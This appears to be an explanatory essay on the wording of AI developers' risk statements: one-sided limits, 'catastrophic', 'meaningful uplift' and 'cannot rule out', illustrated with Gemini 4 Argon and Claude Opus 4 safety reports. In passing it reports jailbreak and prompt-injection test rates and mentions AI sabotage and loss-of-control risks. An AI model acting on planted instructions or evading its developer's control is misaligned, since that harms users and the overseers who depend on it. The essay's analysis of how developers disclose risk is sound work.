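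The choice between a lower and an upper limit also affects what people think the speaker believes. If a product costs between $100 and $150, a shop assistant can truthfully say "more than $100" or "less than $150". The first suggests that it is expensive and the second that it is affordable, so the smaller number makes the price seem higher. Similarly, a lecture with "more than 100" students sounds fuller than one with "less than 150".

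*More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) found the same effect for limits on probabilities in three experiments on climate forecasts. In one task, some participants read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, and others read that the chance was "under 50%". The first group mostly gave reasons why the glacier would melt, while the second mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down, even though a 40% chance fits both descriptions. Participants also thought that "possible" suited "more than" probabilities and "uncertain" suited "less than" probabilities. So an upper limit has negative directionality, like "unlikely", and a lower limit has positive directionality, like "a small possibility".

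People also infer trends. Those who hear that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" some number of degrees expect it to be warmer than today, and those who hear "below" expect it to be colder, even though the speaker hasn't mentioned today's temperature.

Readers also use the direction of a limit to judge whether experts agree. According to the review, two speakers who both give lower limits seem to agree more than two speakers when one gives a lower limit and the other an upper limit, even if those limits are compatible. An expert who revises an estimate seems more consistent after saying "more than" twice than after saying "more than" and then "less than". If a developer first reported that a model could do "more than 20%" of the steps in a dangerous task and later reported "less than 40%", readers could easily think the developer had changed its mind, although a constant 30% fits both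 reports.

Direction can matter more than probability when people look back at a forecast. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described asking people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When a different group imagined that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster was more right. These were verbal probabilities, but limits may work the same way. If so, a developer that gave a harm "under a 50% chance" would look more mistaken after it happened than one that gave "over a 30% chance", even if both had estimated 40%.

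When people see a two-sided range, they usually count every outcome inside it as correctly predicted and rate the forecast much lower once the outcome passes either end, whatever confidence the forecaster attached to the range. If they treat a single limit similarly, they would judge "unlikely to exceed 100" right after 99 deaths and wrong after 101, even though the writer expected such limits to be exceeded some of the time.

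Some upper limits suggest the speaker's attitude more strongly than others. Halberg and Teigen (2009), in *Framing of imprecise quantities*, found that writers use "more than" far more often than "less than" for amounts of money, distances and durations, except when the numbers are very small. An upper limit on a large number therefore stands out. Saying that an academic has published "less than 40 papers" sounds like an insult, whereas "more than 30" could just be a rough count. In a February 2020 count of Google News, "less than" was common only with low percentages. "Fewer than 1%" is thus an ordinary way to describe a small share, and readers may infer less about the writer's attitude from it than from "fewer than 70%".

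How readers interpret a one-sided limit also depends on context. A scientist replying to an exaggerated forecast of sea-level rise might say the rise will be "less than" a metre without meaning that it is trivial. Quoting the reply without the forecast can make the scientist sound callous. The review recommends giving an estimate in more than one way, for example as a range with a probability, followed by a reminder that values outside the range are possible.

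Most of these findings are about prices, temperatures and other everyday quantities, and the review reports the direction of the effects more often than their size. Researchers don't know whether people find a one-sided limit more or less trustworthy than a full range. The closest evidence is a climate study in which people trusted worst-case estimates less than full ranges.

### Limits in AI companies' documents

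The phrase "unlikely to exceed" seems to be rare or absent in the major AI developers' risk documents from 2025 and 2026. But the developers use other wording to give one-sided limits, usually about test results.

In October 2026, for example, Google reported that external jailbreak testing of its model Gemini 4 Argon unlocked fewer than 1% of biological sub-tasks (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, and a sub-task is one piece of a larger job.

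"Fewer than 1%" is much more informative than "very few" because it rules out 5% and readers can compare it with later results. It still covers both 1 sub-task in 10,000 and 9 in 1,000, which differ by a factor of 90. If the test had 100 sub-tasks or fewer, unlocking even one would be at least 1%, so the statement could be true only if the testers unlocked none. A company with a perfect result would normally say so, which suggests that there were more than 100 sub-tasks and that at least one jailbreak worked.

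If the experiments on single limits apply here, readers will focus on the sub-tasks that stayed locked and may assume that the share has fallen since earlier models. If the real share was 0.8%, Google could have written "more than 0.5%" just as accurately, and readers would probably have thought about the sub-tasks that testers unlocked. The assumption that the share has fallen may be correct, but readers could not learn that from the limit. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an Italian news report on the same post, Argon blocks more chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts than its predecessors.

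The same report gives a specific figure for a different kind of attack. In Google's tests, Argon followed hidden instructions planted in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of cases. "Fewer than 1%" would also have been true, but it would have allowed anything from 0 to 9 successes per 1,000 attempts. The specific figure lets a reader estimate about 7 under the test's conditions.

Some developers give limits without a number. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes an input filter that "refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". "Almost all" is a lower limit on refusals and therefore an upper limit on failures, but readers have to choose the number themselves. Both 95% and 99.9% seem reasonable, yet a filter that refuses 95% of these requests lets through fifty times as many as one that refuses 99.9%. The claim also covers only "direct" requests,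 and a person who wants to misuse the model can disguise the request.

The same model card describes Grok 4.20 as refusing "most requests" on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. It lists a violation rate of 0.30, so "most" means about 70% here, which may be far from what readers assume. For ordinary harmful chat requests, the card lists a violation rate of 0.00. If xAI rounded to two decimal places in the usual way, that figure is also a one-sided limit, because any rate below 0.5% would appear as 0.00. It doesn't show that the model never complied.

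Limits can also apply to an attacker's costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reported its tests of four leading models. For two of them, it found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) "below an estimated $14,000".

Developers also use lower limits for harm. For example, Anthropic puts a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe at 50% or more and does not give an upper limit.

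### Why a limit on a test score does not limit harm

Google's figure measures the share of sub-tasks that testers unlocked. To estimate deaths from it, an analyst would also need to know how many people attempt an attack, how much the unlocked help improves their chances, and how many people die when an attack succeeds.

Sub-tasks differ in importance, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose testers unlock four of a test's 500 sub-tasks, or 0.8%. If all four concern information in any undergraduate textbook, an attacker gains almost nothing. But if one of them is the step at which amateurs usually fail, the model could remove the main obstacle to building a weapon. With another model, testers could unlock 20% of the sub-tasks and still be stuck at the hardest step.

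A percentage of sub-tasks can also describe two very different situations. In one, a jailbreak always works on 1% of the sub-tasks and never on the rest, so repeated attempts don't help an attacker. In the other, each attempt at any sub-task has a 1% chance of unlocking it, so an attacker has a 63% chance of unlocking a given sub-task within 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Testers who tried each sub-task once would get a score of about 1% in both situations.

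A limit based on testing also depends on whether the testers' attacks resemble real ones. If testers try 300 attacks drawn at random from all those that people will use, and none works, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But real attackers don't choose at random. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, many others will use it. A test also reflects the testers' time and money, which is why FAR.AI's result includes a price.

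Even a perfect measure of a model's safeguards would not measure its capabilities. If two models each let through 1% of dangerous requests, the one that knows more about biology will usually give the more dangerous answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on Argon's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. A low jailbreak rate is therefore compatible with Google's "cannot rule out" findings about Argon's capabilities.

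The size of the harm matters most. Suppose, generously, that a 1% limit applied to people rather than sub-tasks, and that 1,000 people a year tried to get help with a biological weapon. Fewer than 10 would get that help. If 1 in 1,000 of those people then carried out an attack they could not otherwise have managed, the expected number of extra attacks would be below 0.01 a year.

| Average deaths per attack | Upper limit on expected deaths per year |
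|---|---|
| 133 | 1.3 |
| 1,100 | 11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 |

These numbers are invented, and every row has the same test score. The first two averages come from the exponential tail and the heaviest Pareto tail above, and the third represents a pandemic.

A low score is still useful evidence. If a developer improves its safeguards so that testers unlock 1% of sub-tasks instead of 20%, and nothing else changes, the risk has very probably fallen. The developer can't say how far it has fallen, or how much remains, without estimating the other steps. Some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, contain attempts at those estimates and a numerical upper limit on the harm itself.

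## Words for the size of harm: "severe", "catastrophic", "meaningful uplift"

A developer that wants to estimate or limit harm first has to decide which harms count. Most developers describe them as "severe" or "catastrophic", and some say how many deaths or how much damage they mean. Lawmakers have now also set figures, which often differ from the developers'.

OpenAI uses two sets of figures. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

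The lower figures come from SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, but later amendments adopted California's definition.

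Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers "systemic" risks, which the Act describes as large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It gives no figure for the size of harm, but each developer that signs has to define its own measurable tiers of risk.

The rows below for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta use the developers' wording as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

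| Document | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 risk report | Catastrophic risk | Undefined | Undefined |
| OpenAI, main safety framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Severe harm | Undefined | Undefined |
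| xAI, August 2025 | Threshold for misuse | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes | Scenarios without figures | Scenarios without figures |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
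| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | Undefined | Undefined |

An attack with an AI-designed weapon that killed 400 people would exceed the thresholds in both state laws and in xAI's framework, but it would not be "severe harm" in OpenAI's main framework. The thresholds for financial damage differ even more. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, ten times the state laws' threshold and at most a twentieth of OpenAI's.

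A lower threshold also means a higher probability. Suppose deaths from AI incidents follow the heaviest Pareto tail in the earlier comparison (α = 1.1), starting from 50 deaths. An incident with more than 50 deaths is then about 58 times as probable as one with more than 2,000. A company could therefore correctly estimate a 0.1% chance of "severe harm" and a nearly 6% chance of a legally "catastrophic" incident.

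California's definition of "catastrophic" counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while the figure in OpenAI's legal framework covers only deaths. A chemical attack that killed ten people and badly injured 200 would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI covers such cases elsewhere in the framework by saying that its "systemic" risks include everything California calls catastrophic.

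A definition of severe harm can also affect which dangers a company tracks. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main framework because the risks did not fit its definition. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI's legal framework included a similar category called "harmful manipulation". The EU's code uses a broader definition and requires developers to assess this risk, so the legal framework covers much of what OpenAI had stopped tracking.

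When it released the legal framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In June, OpenAI was still judging test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model, against "severe-harm thresholds". But those thresholds may change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates back to 2023.

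### "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning

In a footnote to its February risk report, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It uses the term in its "plain meaning" and leaves thresholds such as California's to separate compliance documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025.

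But "catastrophic" doesn't refer to a fixed amount of harm. A family might call a house fire catastrophic, and the US insurance industry has long used the word for events that cost insurers $25 million or more. Anthropic's examples suggest something much larger. Its threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons describes potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by official counts, 140,000 times California's threshold.

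The comparison with COVID-19 is more informative than the adjective because most readers remember the pandemic, but "far beyond" could refer to deaths, economic losses or both. The report's summary of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons contains no such comparison, only the phrase "catastrophic harm".

A reader who knows California's law but misses the footnote may think that when Anthropic calls a catastrophic risk very low, it means the risk of any attack that kills more than 50 people. An attack that killed 60 people would not destabilize global systems, so it may not count as catastrophic in Anthropic's sense.

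### A relative increase without a baseline

Anthropic is more precise about sabotage by AI models. A second footnote gives a 50% proportional rise as its example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The absolute size of that rise depends on the starting probability, so the expected number of deaths it adds can vary enormously.

The following table uses invented starting probabilities and a catastrophe that kills 10 million people.

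| Probability before | Probability after a 50% rise | Added probability | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.005 points | 500 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 50,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1 million |

All three rows are "very large" increases by Anthropic's example, but the last adds 2,000 times as many expected deaths as the first. Ranking dangers by this adjective can also put them in the wrong order. A 40% rise is smaller than the one in the example, but from a starting probability of 20% it adds 8 percentage points, 16 times the 0.5 points added by a 50% rise from 1%.

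The starting probability also needs a period, and an analyst has to decide whether it already includes the danger from other companies' AI systems.

A 50% rise in the probability of a catastrophe adds half of its original expected harm, whatever the probability and severity were. Anthropic makes this calculation in a third footnote, where it describes the added expected harm as "about half as big" as that of the catastrophes themselves. The sentence with the footnote says "nearly as big", which few readers would take to mean half. The two descriptions are consistent if the rise would be well above 50%, or if Anthropic was thinking in orders of magnitude, where a factor of two is small.

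The 50% also applies only if the sabotage happens, so a "very large increase" can mean a very small added risk. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 1% and the sabotage has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the sabotage adds 0.5% × 0.1%, or 1 in 200,000, to that probability.

### "Meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" uplift

OpenAI specifies a baseline for measuring uplift, but not how much uplift is "meaningful". A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" refers to help they would not otherwise have had, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

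A developer could report uplift as a ratio, as Anthropic did when it compared people's scores with and without Claude Opus 4, or as the number of extra people who succeed with the model's help. These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose researchers give novices three laboratory tasks of different difficulty and record how many complete each one.

| Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
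|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 |

The model triples the success rate on the hardest task but adds the most successes on the easiest. "Meaningful" could stand for "at least double", which would include the first two tasks but not the third, or for "at least 20 more people in every 100", which would include only the third.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Imagine that 2% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with AI models already on the market, and 11% with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 5.5 times the rate with 2021 tools, but only 1.1 times the rate with existing models. A company would probably call that uplift meaningful if it used OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, but probably not if it used the current market as the baseline.

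Several developers compare their models with what is already available. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind judges its thresholds relative to "widely available" models, and that Meta's threshold requires a model to "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Each released model then raises the baseline for judging the next. Ten releases that each multiplied a success rate by 1.1 could raise it from 10% to 26%, even if no single increase was meaningful.

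OpenAI's legal framework also uses adjectives like these. Its lowest biological and chemical tier covers "minimal" advantage and "minor" uplift, the next requires "meaningful" assistance, and the middle tier for cyberattacks requires "substantial" uplift to small organizations. The biological and chemical tiers give examples of the help involved but no quantities of uplift, although OpenAI says they quantify capabilities. In the "meaningful" tier, the model gives a novice information similar to what they could get by talking to an expert, and this lets them fix problems. An evaluator could apply that description more consistently than the adjective alone.

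Wording can also shift between documents. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI summarizes the High threshold as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The threshold in the main framework refers to known biological threats and doesn't include the word "severe". A reader who applies the framework's definition of severe harm to the system card would conclude that, to reach High, a model must help a novice kill or gravely injure thousands of people. A reader of the threshold itself might think that help with a much smaller attack is enough.

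The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written to inform governments, also uses this kind of language. Its summary says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that models would "meaningfully" help novices develop biological weapons. The summary doesn't say whether this means saving a novice a week or enabling a project the novice could not otherwise complete.

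"Uplift" without an adjective is still unclear about size. In its February report, Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift" to well-resourced groups making novel weapons. Read literally, this means the model could not save an expert even an hour in the library. Anthropic presumably means uplift above some level that matters, but readers have to guess what that level is.

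Developers can be more exact when the capability is speed. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement states both a ratio and a baseline. It includes a model that, for several months, produces a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took 20 weeks in 2024.

Google DeepMind had a similar threshold and made it vaguer. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI research "substantially accelerating". Version 3.0 kept "substantially" but removed the doubling and replaced the dates with "historical rates". The company may have decided that the old figures were wrong, but readers can no longer tell how much acceleration counts as substantial or which years to compare it with.

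### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. The researchers checked whether each company described its tolerance in words for every kind of risk, and whether it expressed that tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

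They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, where 10% means a company barely acknowledged the criterion and 50% means it gave moderate detail with important gaps. On risk tolerance overall, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the other companies scored below 10%.

Companies did better when they only had to describe the tolerance. Meta scored 75% because it lists specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. xAI scored 50% for its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, but lost marks because it sets no tolerance for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

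No company combined severity with probability. OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion because it puts figures on severe harm but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta also scored 10%, only for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. The scale is too coarse to show which of the two companies tells readers more about the size of a harm.

The study also found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as an example of the vague wording that companies used instead.

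The scores apply to the framework documents, and a company with a vague framework may have precise rules internally. The researchers admit that scoring required judgment, and SaferAI helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The study also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The finding about severity and probability depends less on judgment than the exact percentages do, because anyone can check whether a framework contains such a figure.

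### Why developers leave the size open

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says it has two definitions because its main framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect the company's changing practices, and so may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Anthropic similarly says that its risk report focuses on the threats the company considers most important and may not meet every legal requirement. That focus is a good reason not to copy California's threshold, but it doesn't explain why the report has no threshold of its own.

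Other explanations concern the evidence. Anthropic calls its threat model for novel weapons "inherently uncertain", and Google DeepMind declined to set acceptable levels of risk from misaligned models because it considered those thresholds exploratory. Stelling and colleagues think companies may lack suitable methods for analysing such risks, and that some flexibility is reasonable in a young field. They also report an argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments.

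Uncertainty is a better reason for a company to omit a probability than to leave "severe" undefined. Nobody knows the chance that an AI model will help kill 2,000 people, but a company needs no data to decide that 2,000 deaths would be severe. OpenAI made that decision without stating the probability. Uncertainty is a better reason to leave "meaningful uplift" undefined, because a company that wants its threshold to correspond to a given number of deaths must estimate how the extra help from a model would change real attacks.

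Competition may also discourage fixed figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Precise promises also carry legal risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to avoid "unacceptable" harm than a promise to keep the annual chance of 100 deaths below 0.1%. Stelling and colleagues respond that this legal risk is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

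A company can also act on a threshold without estimating the harm, if the threshold describes the capability concretely. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework says only that this "could lead to catastrophe". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached this level, and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with access to tools. OpenAI would still need at least a rough estimate of deaths to explain to outsiders whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

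### The severity effect

When readers have to imagine the size of a harm, the size they imagine may also affect how probable they think it is. People tend to interpret the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. In the extremity effect, the probability word instead influences the size that people imagine.

Weber and Hilton (1990) report three experiments in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*. They asked people what number a probability word stood for in different scenarios, and varied the medical condition the word was applied to. People gave higher numbers for more serious conditions, but their answers also depended on how common they thought each condition was.

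This second influence complicates the result, because serious conditions are often rare. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in 1986 that people give a probability word a lower number when the event is less common. A forecaster who says snow is "likely" in the mountains of North Carolina seems to mean a higher chance in December than in October. Someone told that a rare and deadly disease is "possible" may therefore raise their estimate of its probability because the disease is deadly and lower it because the disease is rare.

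Some researchers expected severity to have the opposite effect. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, had science students describe weather events that all had a 10% chance, and the students used stronger wording for a hurricane than for a little snow. If readers expect this exaggeration and correct for it, they will underestimate the chance of a disaster when a scientific body uses one fixed scale for everything. But hurricanes are also rarer than snow in many places, so rarity could explain part of the difference.

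Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, tried to separate the effect of an outcome's severity from the effect of how common it is. In three studies, they varied the severity without giving participants any reason to think the event was more or less common. Participants still gave probability words higher numbers when the outcome was severe, so how common the events were can't explain the whole effect.

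Researchers disagree about the cause. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, argue that listeners allow for politeness, treating "possibly" partly as a sign of tact. Participants imagined a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. They more often thought the doctor was softening bad news when the condition was deafness, and those who thought so judged the condition more likely.

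Harris and Corner favour the explanation that people might lean towards the higher end of what a vague word allows because underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who underestimates the chance of a flood may drown, while overestimating it may only waste an afternoon moving furniture. An earlier experiment by Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) supports this account. Participants judged probabilities from a visual display, without any probability words, and still gave higher estimates when a controllable event had extremely bad consequences. Tact cannot explain that result, though it could still add to the effect when a doctor is speaking.

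Both explanations could apply when a developer says a catastrophe is "unlikely". Readers may suspect the company of softening bad news about its own product, and they have good reason to fear underestimating a catastrophe. But AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, so they may also treat the event as rare and lower their estimate. None of these experiments used statements about AI, and they do not show which effect would be stronger.

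Disagreement about the size of a harm would probably matter much more than disagreement about its probability. Suppose one reader takes "catastrophic" to mean 51 deaths and "unlikely" to mean 15%, while another takes "catastrophic" to mean 7 million deaths and, because that is so much worse, takes "unlikely" to mean 25%. The first reader would infer an expected harm of about 8 deaths, and the second 1.75 million. The difference in probability accounts for a factor of less than 2, and the difference in size for a factor of about 137,000.

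## "Cannot rule out" in decisions to release a model

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Since 2025, several companies have said they "cannot rule out" that their strongest models have reached one. Companies mostly use the phrase to explain why they added safeguards, although it sounds like a statement about probability.

### Three meanings of the phrase

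Taken literally, "we cannot rule out X" means only that the probability of X is above zero, which is very close to what Kent said "possible" means. Almost any claim meets that standard. For example, nobody can rule out, in this sense, that a chatbot from 2020 once gave a poisoner a useful hint.

The phrase can also mean that the developer tested the model and did not find enough evidence that it lacks a capability. This can happen because the model did well on the tests, or because the tests were too few or too easy to show anything. A company that ran no tests could truthfully say that it cannot rule out any capability.

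In release decisions, "cannot rule out" usually also means that the developer will act as if the model had reached the threshold. A developer can sensibly apply this decision rule whether it thinks the probability that the model has reached the threshold is 5% or 80%.

Suppose stronger safeguards would cost a company $20 million in staff, computing and lost customers. If the model has reached the threshold and the company releases it without them, the expected harm is $1 billion. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, and assume the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. They are then worth adding if

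p × $1 billion > $20 million

which is true whenever p is above 2%.

| Probability that the model has reached the threshold | Expected harm without safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $20 million | Release without them |
| 5% | $50 million | $20 million | Add them |
| 80% | $800 million | $20 million | Add them |

The company could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" in every row. It would also take the same steps in the last two rows, although the expected harm without safeguards is sixteen times higher at 80% than at 5%. The safeguards remove that difference only if they work perfectly. If they prevent only 90% of the harm, the remaining expected harm is $5 million at 5% and $80 million at 80%.

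A reader who knows that a company follows this kind of rule can infer that the probability is above the company's cut-off. But the reader has to guess the cut-off, which depends on how the company weighs the harm against the cost of safeguards. The amounts above are invented, and for a weapon that could kill millions of people, a sensible cut-off could be far below 2%.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

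The phrase became prominent in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and had used the second level, ASL-2, for all its earlier models. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which has stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model met the relevant capability threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons.

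In an uplift trial by Anthropic, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had help from a Claude model, while the controls had only the internet. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a score of 63% ± 13 for participants who used Opus 4 and 25% for the controls. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), an article on a Zimbabwean technology site, quotes the resulting uplift of 2.53 times, which is below Anthropic's stated threshold of 2.8 times.

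Opus 4 scored below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic still could not rule out that the model had the capability. If 2.8 had been a rule-out threshold, meaning a score below which a developer treats a dangerous capability as absent, Opus 4 would have passed. Anthropic instead judged the result "sufficiently close" to the threshold to justify ASL-3.

The margin of error helps explain this. If the control score is held at 25%, the threshold uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above the 63% that participants scored with Opus 4. The margin of 13 points gives scores from 50% to 76%, or an uplift of about 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the threshold.

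The control score is uncertain too. If the controls' true average were 20%, a score of 63% would be an uplift of 3.15, well above the threshold, but if it were 30%, the uplift would be only 2.1. Because a small error in the control score can change the ratio a lot, the uncertainty is wider than 2.0 to 3.0.

The company's policy also put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed the higher level if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

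Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 times, which corresponds to a score of about 42%, about 27 points below the threshold. Even with Opus 4's margin of 13 points, its uplift would reach only about 2.2 times. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Opus 4's uplift was 90% of the threshold and Sonnet 4's was 61%, so on this trial Anthropic's standard for "sufficiently far below" was somewhere between the two. A model with an uplift of 2.1, or 75% of the threshold, might or might not have met that standard.

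### How probable was it?

Even these fairly detailed results don't give a single probability that Opus 4's true uplift was above 2.8, because the probability depends on what the 13 points measure. The following estimates hold the control score at 25%, assume that errors follow a bell curve and that Sonnet 4 has the same margin as Opus 4, and use no evidence from outside the trial.

| If the 13 points are | Chance that Opus 4's uplift exceeds 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4's does |
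|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of scores among ten participants | 4% | Practically zero |
| A 95% margin of error | 15% | 1 in 60,000 |
| One standard error of the average | 30% | 2% |

"Cannot rule out" would reasonably describe Opus 4 in any of these rows. Allowing for uncertainty in the control score would raise both models' chances of being above the threshold. But on every reading of the trial, Opus 4 is at least fifteen times as likely as Sonnet 4 to be above it.

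These chances concern the score in the trial, which measured the quality of written plans. A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work. An increase from 25% to 63% might add very little danger if nearly every plan below 90% would fail in practice, or a great deal if the main obstacle for most novices is getting from a poor plan to a passable one.

The ratio also has a maximum, because no score can be above 100%. With controls at 25%, the largest possible uplift is 4. If the controls had scored 36% or more, even a perfect score would have left the uplift below 2.8. So if the internet became helpful enough to raise the controls' score to that level, a developer that relied on the ratio alone could rule out the capability however good its model was.

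In addition to a trial, Anthropic used expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, along with virology tasks, knowledge questions and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). Several results near a threshold are more worrying than one, but they are hard to combine into a probability because a model that is good at one biology test is usually good at the others.

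On its own, "cannot rule out" is compatible with a model just over the threshold and with one far beyond it. But the company did rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3, which makes it much less likely that the model is far beyond the threshold.

Without such an upper limit, readers may treat "cannot rule out" like "possible" and picture the greatest capability they can imagine, even though the evidence is a higher score for written plans.

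### Gemini 4 Argon

In its October 2026 assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model had reached some capability thresholds, and it ruled out others "with reasonable confidence".

"Ruled out with reasonable confidence" is a weaker claim than "ruled out", but it doesn't specify a probability either. If "reasonable" means 99%, there is still a 1% chance that the model has the capability. If it means 80%, the chance is 20%, which is higher than some of the estimates above for Opus 4. One company's "ruled out with reasonable confidence" could therefore describe a more dangerous model than another company's "cannot rule out".

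When the two phrases appear in the same document, they can help define each other. If Google had said that "reasonable confidence" means at least 90%, readers would know that "cannot rule out" means a probability of about 10% or more, though that range would still extend to near certainty.

Readers also need to know which threshold each verdict is about. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has both "tracked" and "critical" capability levels. In Google's safety report on Argon, the assessments of weapons and loss of control use both levels, while those of cyberattacks and harmful manipulation use only critical ones. Failing to rule out a tracked level would not mean failing to rule out a critical one, so a news story reporting only that Google "could not rule out dangerous capabilities" leaves out a large part of the finding.

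Google released Argon with safeguards that operate during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Outside testers examined misuse for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, but Google's evaluations of its safeguards against misuse cover only cyberattacks and weapons. The "fewer than 1%" jailbreak result that Dragan and Popa reported is also about safeguards, not capabilities.

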